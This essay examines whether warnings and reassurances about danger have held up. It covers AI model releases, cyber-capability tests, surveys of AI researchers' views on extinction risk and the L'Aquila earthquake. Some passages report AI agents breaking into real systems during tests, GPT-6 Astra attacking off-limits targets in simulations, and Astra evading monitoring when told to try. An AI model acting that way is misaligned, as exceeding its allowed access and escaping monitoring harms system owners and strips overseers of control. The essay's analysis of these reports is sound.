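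People who reassure the public deserve the same scrutiny. The Pentagon has its own reasons to want AI development to continue, just as Meta had a commercial reason to oppose strict licensing. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature, because he gave up his job. But sincerity doesn't show that he is right, since Sagan was also sincere about the smoke from Kuwait and was wrong.

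## AI developers' warnings about particular models

AI developers also issue warnings about specific models. Outsiders can test some of these within months, whereas nobody can yet check whether AI will wipe out humanity. Such a warning usually contains a claim about capability, such as that the model can break into well-protected computers, and a claim about harm, such as that criminals will use it to attack hospitals. Testers can measure capability in a laboratory, but harm also depends on who gets the model, what they want to do with it and how well their targets defend themselves.

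### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It therefore released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and withheld the full version, with about 1.5 billion. OpenAI said it was not sure this was the right decision.

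Many researchers ridiculed the idea that a text generator was too dangerous to publish. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had released a similar model in stages. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes work, and that somebody had to set them.

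OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over the following months. In August, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that OpenAI still planned to publish the full model but might change its mind if people used the 774-million-parameter version maliciously. The same month, two recent Brown University graduates announced that they had built a copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after announcing it. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no sign that anyone was doing it. They conceded they could not know about every threat.

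Judging by what happened, OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 overstated the danger, but only mildly, because it described what people could do with the model rather than what they would do. OpenAI wrote in November that misuse would become more likely if text generators became more reliable and coherent, which suggests that GPT-2 was not yet good enough to be very useful to propagandists. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger later models. Even those campaigns had apparently gained little extra audience from the technology.

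### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and described it in a 244-page document. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that these capabilities "could reshape cybersecurity". It gave partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so they could repair important software.

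Anthropic later added more partners and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a conditional claim about how many people depend on the partners' software, not an estimate of how likely such an attack is or how much Mythos would add to the risk.

There was reason to suspect that Anthropic's warning was a sales pitch. A company that calls its product too powerful to sell is also praising it, and Anthropic's partners included some of the world's largest buyers of software. By September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings that might set records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If Anthropic was exaggerating, that was ordinary hype rather than "criti-hype". But withholding a model costs money, and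 according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the company had a history of caution.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had the model attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

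These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance, but not the idea that it could break into anything. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. A newer version later took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also successfully attacked a simulated industrial control system, which the first version had failed to do.

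AISI appears to have underestimated the pace of progress. It tracks how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this time doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate implies almost a threefold increase in a year, and the second nearly a sixfold increase. Newer models then exceeded the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

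Restricting Mythos could delay wider access to similar hacking capabilities for only a limited time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in AISI's tests. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that this may not hold for a jump as large as Mythos. Anthropic now lets security teams apply for access to its newest models, including a later version of Mythos.

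### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unfinished model named Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

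On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to qualify. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and paused some training for two weeks after its agents, though not Astra, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. The company acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

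OpenAI combined this warning with reassurance. It called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But AISI ran its own simulations and reported later that month, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, that Astra attacked off-limits targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios were different, so both results may be accurate. OpenAI therefore had good evidence about one kind of situation but too little for a general reassurance. It was more forthcoming about another weakness, saying in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try.

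The capability claim has held up better than the reassurance. The testing company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of its hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, although neither solved any in the most difficult class. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a tougher trial, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

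| Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The test conditions favored the models. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. The network had automatic protection but nobody responding to the intrusion, and one standard Windows defense was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

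Even so, the models were given only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it, which closely matches the second way to qualify as "Critical". AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The five hours in that headline, and in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), are less than a third of the median time. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to take the result seriously.

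### The attacks that people feared

Warnings about harm have a more mixed record. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI would transform hacking within months. On August 27 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for many AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, water plants and other essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

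According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software makers were soon fixing flaws at record rates, but by September 22 nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The patches may have prevented some attacks, so the lack of a rise did not prove the warnings wrong. Some of the clearest incidents over the summer came from the AI developers. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Restricting who may use a model does not prevent accidents inside the company that built it.

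On November 3 the head of Britain's cyber agency warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen incidents increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The forecast had begun to come true, but not in the way the developers' announcements suggested. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness but relied on cheap open models, illegally resold access and victims who had neglected basic precautions.

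Claims about capability have therefore fared better than claims about harm, at least since GPT-2. One reason is that testers can run an attack simulation on each new model, but must wait for criminals to act before they can measure harm. Harm is also easier to miss, because a victim may never learn that the intruder used AI. Eight months without a catastrophic attack is weak evidence against a small risk. If Mythos and its successors had created a 10% annual chance of such an attack, there would still be about a 93% chance of seeing none in eight months. The developers have given no such probability for others to check.

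### The cryptography statement of December 2026

A warning about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secret and proves who sent it, is harder to check. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic had published attacks that Mythos Preview helped find on two encryption or signature methods, and said that the attacks affected no system in use. Outsiders could examine these attacks. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it works. More subtle improvements need a proof, and experts have to confirm that the proof answers the right question.

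On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They published no methods and restricted access to the findings. They also urged everyone to adopt the new standards faster and moved their own changeover, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

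In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) took the companies' statement to mean that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent. That is a fair reading, but "immediate" does not rule out later harm. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how, so a weakness that threatens nobody today could still expose secrets that must be kept for years. The companies have not said which systems have the weaknesses, so it is unclear whether this risk applies here.

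Secrecy is reasonable when publication would help attackers, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the companies overstated or understated the risk. Some indirect evidence comes from the US National Security Agency, which had been told of the findings and on December 2 advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. The companies also decided to replace their own systems years early, which is costly and suggests they privately think the danger is closer than a casual reader might infer from the word "immediate".

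## Whether AI researchers say less than they believe

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused his colleagues of saying less in public than they believed. Zeteo reprinted his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he had heard the same people express fear. James Hansen had described similar behavior among glaciologists, which he called scientific reticence. Both men relied on conversations that outsiders could not check.

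The charge is easier to test for AI because thousands of AI researchers have answered anonymous surveys about catastrophe, and forecasters made predictions about AI in 2022 that can now be checked against what happened.

### What researchers say anonymously

An anonymous survey can help show whether AI researchers say less than they believe, because nobody can hold their answers against them. If researchers hold back in public, their anonymous answers should be gloomier than their public statements.

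Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known survey, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, promised to anonymize the results, and received 2,778 responses. They worded the question about extinction in three ways, and each respondent saw at most one.

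| Possible cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The median in the last row is twice the median in the first, but it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Wording affected the dates too. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. The survey is good evidence that many researchers took extinction seriously in 2023, but not that they had a precise probability in mind.

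Only 15% of the people invited to take Grace and colleagues' survey responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics did the same, the results would be too pessimistic. On one question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the most extreme case, where none of the people who didn't respond would have given that answer, the share among everyone invited would be about 6%. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting worried researchers, and found no sign of a large bias.

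The estimates researchers gave publicly after Coxon resigned were at least as high as these medians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high".

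Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just discovered that researchers discuss such odds. But in a 2023 survey, public since January 2024, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, had already put the odds at 10% or more, although over a longer period than Hubinger's decade. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had also called in July 2026 for an international framework that could slow development.

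So AI researchers as a group have not kept their fears secret. This does not rule out Coxon's claim, because the people who speak in public are not the ones who answered the survey. Neither the survey nor public statements would reveal an executive who says 10% on television but thinks 40%.

### Newer surveys and a question nobody has answered

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which draws on 4,260 survey responses. Asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, while 4% named alignment and control, 9% misinformation and 11% malicious use. In an earlier account of the survey, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), the team complained that the range of views among researchers was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". If they are right,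 the public hears more alarm than most researchers feel, the opposite of Hansen's complaint.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% therefore measures priorities and is weak evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is. The team behind that survey also collected the answers in June and July 2024, earlier than its publication date suggests, and the final sample was only 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited.

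Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of those who answered Grace's question about speed wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Different questions and samples could explain some of the difference.

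None of these results shows whether researchers hold back. The closest questions Grace and colleagues report are about other people's views. For example, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A worried researcher who knows that colleagues think this has a reason to keep quiet, but the result does not show how many researchers do so.

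A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of specialists, suggested that publicity might favor lower estimates. Researchers could test this by asking half of a random sample to answer under their own names and the other half anonymously. They could also use a method from political science that lets people answer embarrassing questions without admitting anything directly. One group receives four harmless statements, and each member reports only how many are true of them. A second group receives the same four plus "I have played down my fears about AI in public". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of the second group have played down their fears.

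### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). By 2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group assigned to AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
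|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so the mistakes were not independent. General caution about technology doesn't fully explain them, because the forecasters were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and about green hydrogen, which cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024 rather than the $3.50–4.50 they expected.

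The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert on a later panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That suggests faster progress, although helping with a proof is easier than finding one alone.

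Panelists have since raised their expectations slightly. In a survey from April and May, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they estimated when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' estimate was 2047.

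The panel's median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI executives' warnings about imminent superintelligence. That could mean the executives exaggerate, but the panelists' profession has usually underestimated AI progress.

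### Why slow forecasts are not the same as reassurance

Forecasters who competed on accuracy had no obvious reason to hide what they thought. They underestimated AI progress, but they probably reported what they believed, so their errors are not evidence that they were holding back.

A forecaster who underestimates the pace of AI progress may greatly understate the near-term risk of catastrophe but only slightly understate the long-term risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass people by 2035, a 90% chance that it will by 2100, and a 10% chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 2% by 2035 and 9% by 2100. If the chance for 2035 should have been 60%, the risk by 2035 triples to 6%. But the risk by 2100 cannot exceed 10% unless faster progress also makes catastrophe more likely by leaving people less time to prepare.

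That last possibility is one of the main points of disagreement, and the tournament does little to resolve it. Participants whose near-term forecasts were more accurate were neither more nor less worried about human extinction than the others. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad medal deserves some trust on how fast AI will progress, but not necessarily on what powerful AI would do.

### What could keep researchers quiet

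Many leading AI researchers work for and own shares in the companies whose products they would be criticizing. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever disparaging the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements.

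Contracts like these could have produced a silence that outsiders took for a lack of concern. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop using such terms. Nanda signed under his own name, but all four signatories then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

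Geoffrey Hinton described a milder pressure when he left Google in May 2023. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Such tact, though not censorship, can also make a public statement weaker than the speaker's belief.

The law gives researchers who speak out limited protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to managers. It does not protect a researcher who tells a newspaper that AI development as a whole is frightening. Anna Wang backed Coxon while still employed at Anthropic, but specified that she was writing in a "personal capacity".

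Researchers who warn of catastrophe also risk looking foolish. One person who answered O'Donovan's survey complained of people who treat AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", and another dismissed scenarios like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Warnings can also draw political attacks. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it.

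AI researchers can also give low estimates of catastrophic risk because they have never studied the arguments for it, rather than because they are holding back. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety research.

### What could push them toward alarm

Hubinger's post giving a risk above 10% had 40.2 million views when Zeteo reprinted it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied more carefully that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but saw many ways AI could go badly, and his post had 506,000 views. Hubinger has a more senior job and posted earlier, which accounts for some of the difference, but a researcher who wants to be heard can see that less careful statements spread further.

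Safety researchers also depend on funders who consider the danger serious, and a company can benefit if people think its product is powerful. But who chooses to go into safety research may matter most. About one in ten of Grace's respondents gave at least a 25% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If people that worried were ten times as likely as everyone else to go into safety research, they would make up just over half the field. Reporters looking for an expert on AI risk would then usually find someone far more worried than the average AI researcher, even if everyone spoke honestly.

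Selection can work in the other direction inside the companies. People who think building advanced AI is reckless may refuse to do it, or resign as Coxon did, leaving colleagues who are less worried. Drake Thomas of Anthropic insisted that fear was common among those who stayed, and wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. That is evidence of his own sincerity, but he could only guess how his colleagues felt.

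### Soares and the case for courage

Nate Soares thinks people who worry about AI routinely say less than they believe. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published while he was promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes a dinner at which he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran develop nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a greater worry, and that the process could start within three years.

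Soares objects in particular to people who believe the danger is substantial but tell politicians to act "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". This cost-loss argument is valid whatever the speaker believes, but a listener will naturally infer that the speaker also thinks the chance is small. Someone who privately puts the risk at 50% and argues this way has understated it relative to their own belief.

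He also thinks that caution fails as a tactic. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047, the California safety bill vetoed in 2024, thought it might have become law if its terms had been slightly weaker. But Soares thinks that because the bill asked for little more than annual safety reports, it did not look like a response to a threat of extinction, and politicians suspected an attempt to control an ordinary industry. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

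His newer evidence was the book's reception. Of seven national security professionals whom he and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified endorsement. Most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately. That private praise is evidence that politicians are reticent. The AI workers' silence is harder to interpret, since they may have been afraid to speak, too busy, or unconvinced that everyone would die.

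Readers who replied to Soares accepted parts of his advice. One agreed that people should state their concerns without embarrassment, but pointed out that the concern need not be as extreme as his. Another warned that treating a disputed belief as obvious makes listeners feel misjudged. Soares answered that he was not asking anyone to fake certainty. He had also written that hardly anyone who had studied the subject thought the chance of disaster was really small, and a third reader corrected him, having met educated skeptics who put it at 1% or less. Such courage brings public statements closer to beliefs without making the beliefs more accurate.

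### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment. Governments requested it after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. An advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD commented on drafts, but the writers decided the final text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

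The 2025 edition did not attempt a consensus estimate of the probability that people would lose control of AI. It reported that some experts considered this implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This avoided the problem that Oreskes and her colleagues found in climate panels, where a range acceptable to everyone left out the worst cases. But it did not say how many experts held each view, so readers could not tell whether the most alarming view was common or rare.

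Some of the edition's cautious statements did not last long. The edition said that AI could handle hacking tasks of low to medium complexity, which was a fair summary of the evidence in 2024, but by April 2026 Mythos could take over a simulated company network. It also reported broad agreement that existing AI lacked the abilities needed for people to lose control of it. The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 do not contradict this, because people regained control, but they make it less reassuring.

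OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model after the writers had finished the report but before it was published, so Bengio added a note reminding readers that AI had improved since the risk assessments were written. In October 2025 his team began publishing shorter updates between the annual reports.

Statements about existing systems can become outdated even if they were correct when written. The report's forecast was almost impossible to refute, because the writers said that progress in the coming years might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. They were honest about the disagreement among experts, but a government deciding how quickly to prepare needed to know which pace the writers thought most likely.

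### How AI research compares with climate science

| | Climate science | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Main employers | Universities and public agencies | Universities, but also the companies that sell AI |
| Typical forecasting error | Little overall bias on global temperature; polar ice loss often too low | Progress in abilities too slow |
| Private belief | Expected warming is close to published projections | Many give extinction at least 10%; no published consensus to compare |
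| Assessment panel | Publishes agreed ranges | Lists conflicting views |
| Check on the outcome | Decades of measurements | Tests of ability, but none of extinction |

Hansen's argument applies best to the AI companies. The Department of Energy cut his funding, but he kept his job at NASA and went on criticizing energy policy. Before May 2024, an OpenAI employee could have lost a great deal of money for criticizing the company, even after leaving it. Coxon's claim about softened phrasing is therefore plausible, but to prove it he would need to show what particular people said in private and in public.

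The argument applies less well to the field as a whole. Hansen could not name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with him, whereas several colleagues publicly supported Coxon within two days. The fear of crying wolf should also restrain AI researchers less. Measurements can embarrass someone who predicts a fast rise in sea level within a decade or two, but a decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence against a 10% chance of extinction.

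AI researchers also disagree far more than climate scientists about the most likely outcome. Most of the IPCC authors surveyed in recent years expected between about 2 and 4 °C of warming. Among prominent AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. A public estimate of 10% would be far below what Yampolskiy believes and far above what LeCun believes, so an average for the profession cannot show whether either of them says less than he believes.

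## What wrong warnings and wrong reassurances cost

Scientists who worry about false alarms assume that one will make the public stop listening. Those who play down a danger may assume that nobody will blame them. Stephen Schneider's double ethical bind depends on a further assumption, that a warning loses its effect if it includes the scientists' doubts. Researchers have tested how people react to false alarms and to stated uncertainty, though often with invented messages. The evidence about wrong reassurances comes mainly from an Italian court case.

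### The L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009 a swarm of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy with a history of deadly ones. None exceeded a magnitude of about 2.5 until March 30, when one measured 4.1, according to Physics World. Meanwhile a laboratory technician was predicting a large earthquake based on radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground, and the authorities had accused him of spreading fear.

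Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the government's expert committee on major risks for the next day. According to Rosen (2014), wiretap evidence later indicated that he had called it as a "media move" to calm the public. The scientists at the meeting raised the possibility of a major earthquake, according to Science Chronicle (2016). But Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told the public that there was "no danger", saying that the small shocks were relieving pressure underground.

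That reasoning was wrong. The earthquake that struck on April 6, six days after the meeting, killed more than 300 people. It had a magnitude of 6.3, and each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so it released about 2,000 times as much energy as the largest shock a week earlier. Small shocks cannot release that much energy, and a swarm makes a large earthquake more likely.

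The Italian government then appointed an international commission of seismologists, which reported in 2011 on how much such activity raises the odds. In short-term forecasts, the chance of a large earthquake can rise to 100 to 1,000 times its usual level, but it typically stays below 1% a day. For example, if the usual chance is 1 in 200,000 a day, a thousandfold increase brings it to 0.5%. De Bernardinis could truthfully have said that a large earthquake was unlikely, as long as he added that it was much more likely than before the swarm.

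Residents could have used that information. About 300 of the city's roughly 70,000 people died, or 1 in 230. If the chance of such an earthquake was as high as 1% a day, an average resident's risk of dying was about 1 in 23,000 a day. That was probably too low to justify emptying the city for weeks. But people in old stone houses faced a higher risk, and they could have avoided much of it by sleeping in their cars.

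Prosecutors argued that 29 of the victims would have gone outside if the experts had not reassured them, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Nobody can be sure of that, but in October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. PreventionWeb reports that the sentence was suspended. Italy's supreme court upheld the result a year later, according to *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*. Bertolaso was tried separately, and ANSA (2016) reported his acquittal.

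The L'Aquila case shows that people can be punished for reassuring the public as well as for warning too much. Newspapers mocked NASA for its 1992 ozone warning, but the L'Aquila scientists spent two years facing prison over a reassurance that someone else had given. But the harm in L'Aquila came within a week, and grieving relatives could identify the officials they blamed. A scientist who understates sea level rise in 2100 runs no comparable risk. Health officials running the 1976 swine flu program likewise feared doing too little because deaths would have come quickly.

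### How people hear "unlikely"

The American writer David Wolman blamed the first verdict largely on a misunderstanding. He wrote that when a scientist calls something "improbable", other people hear "it ain't gonna happen" (*Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*, 2014). That does not excuse the words "no danger", which are hard to misunderstand, but experiments support his general point.

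Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility" in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one experiment, 481 British participants saw a graph of how many climate models supported each amount of sea level rise. They took both phrases to mean a probability of around 20%. But when they picked an amount that fitted the phrase, 60% of those given "unlikely" chose one that no model had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility". Participants were also more likely to think a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues.

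The IPCC's guidelines prescribe "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%. A scientist who follows them could call a danger with a one-in-five chance "unlikely", and a reader could take that to mean that no evidence supports it. In another of the experiments, however, the wording did not affect how concerned people felt. All the studies were online, so they do not show how people would respond to a real emergency.

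### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

Tornadoes provide some of the best evidence from real warnings, because about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent local warnings that had been false. In a regression that allowed for other differences between the tornadoes, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

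This is a substantial effect on real casualties. But Simmons and Sutter also found that longer warning times reduced deaths by a similar amount. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties simply by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Because their study compares different places, unmeasured differences such as weaker houses might explain part of the result.

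Surveys have found less evidence that false alarms make people complacent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking shelter, and people generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 missed places that had been ordered to evacuate, and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on decisions to leave. Both studies concern real warnings, but they rely on what people say they did or would do.

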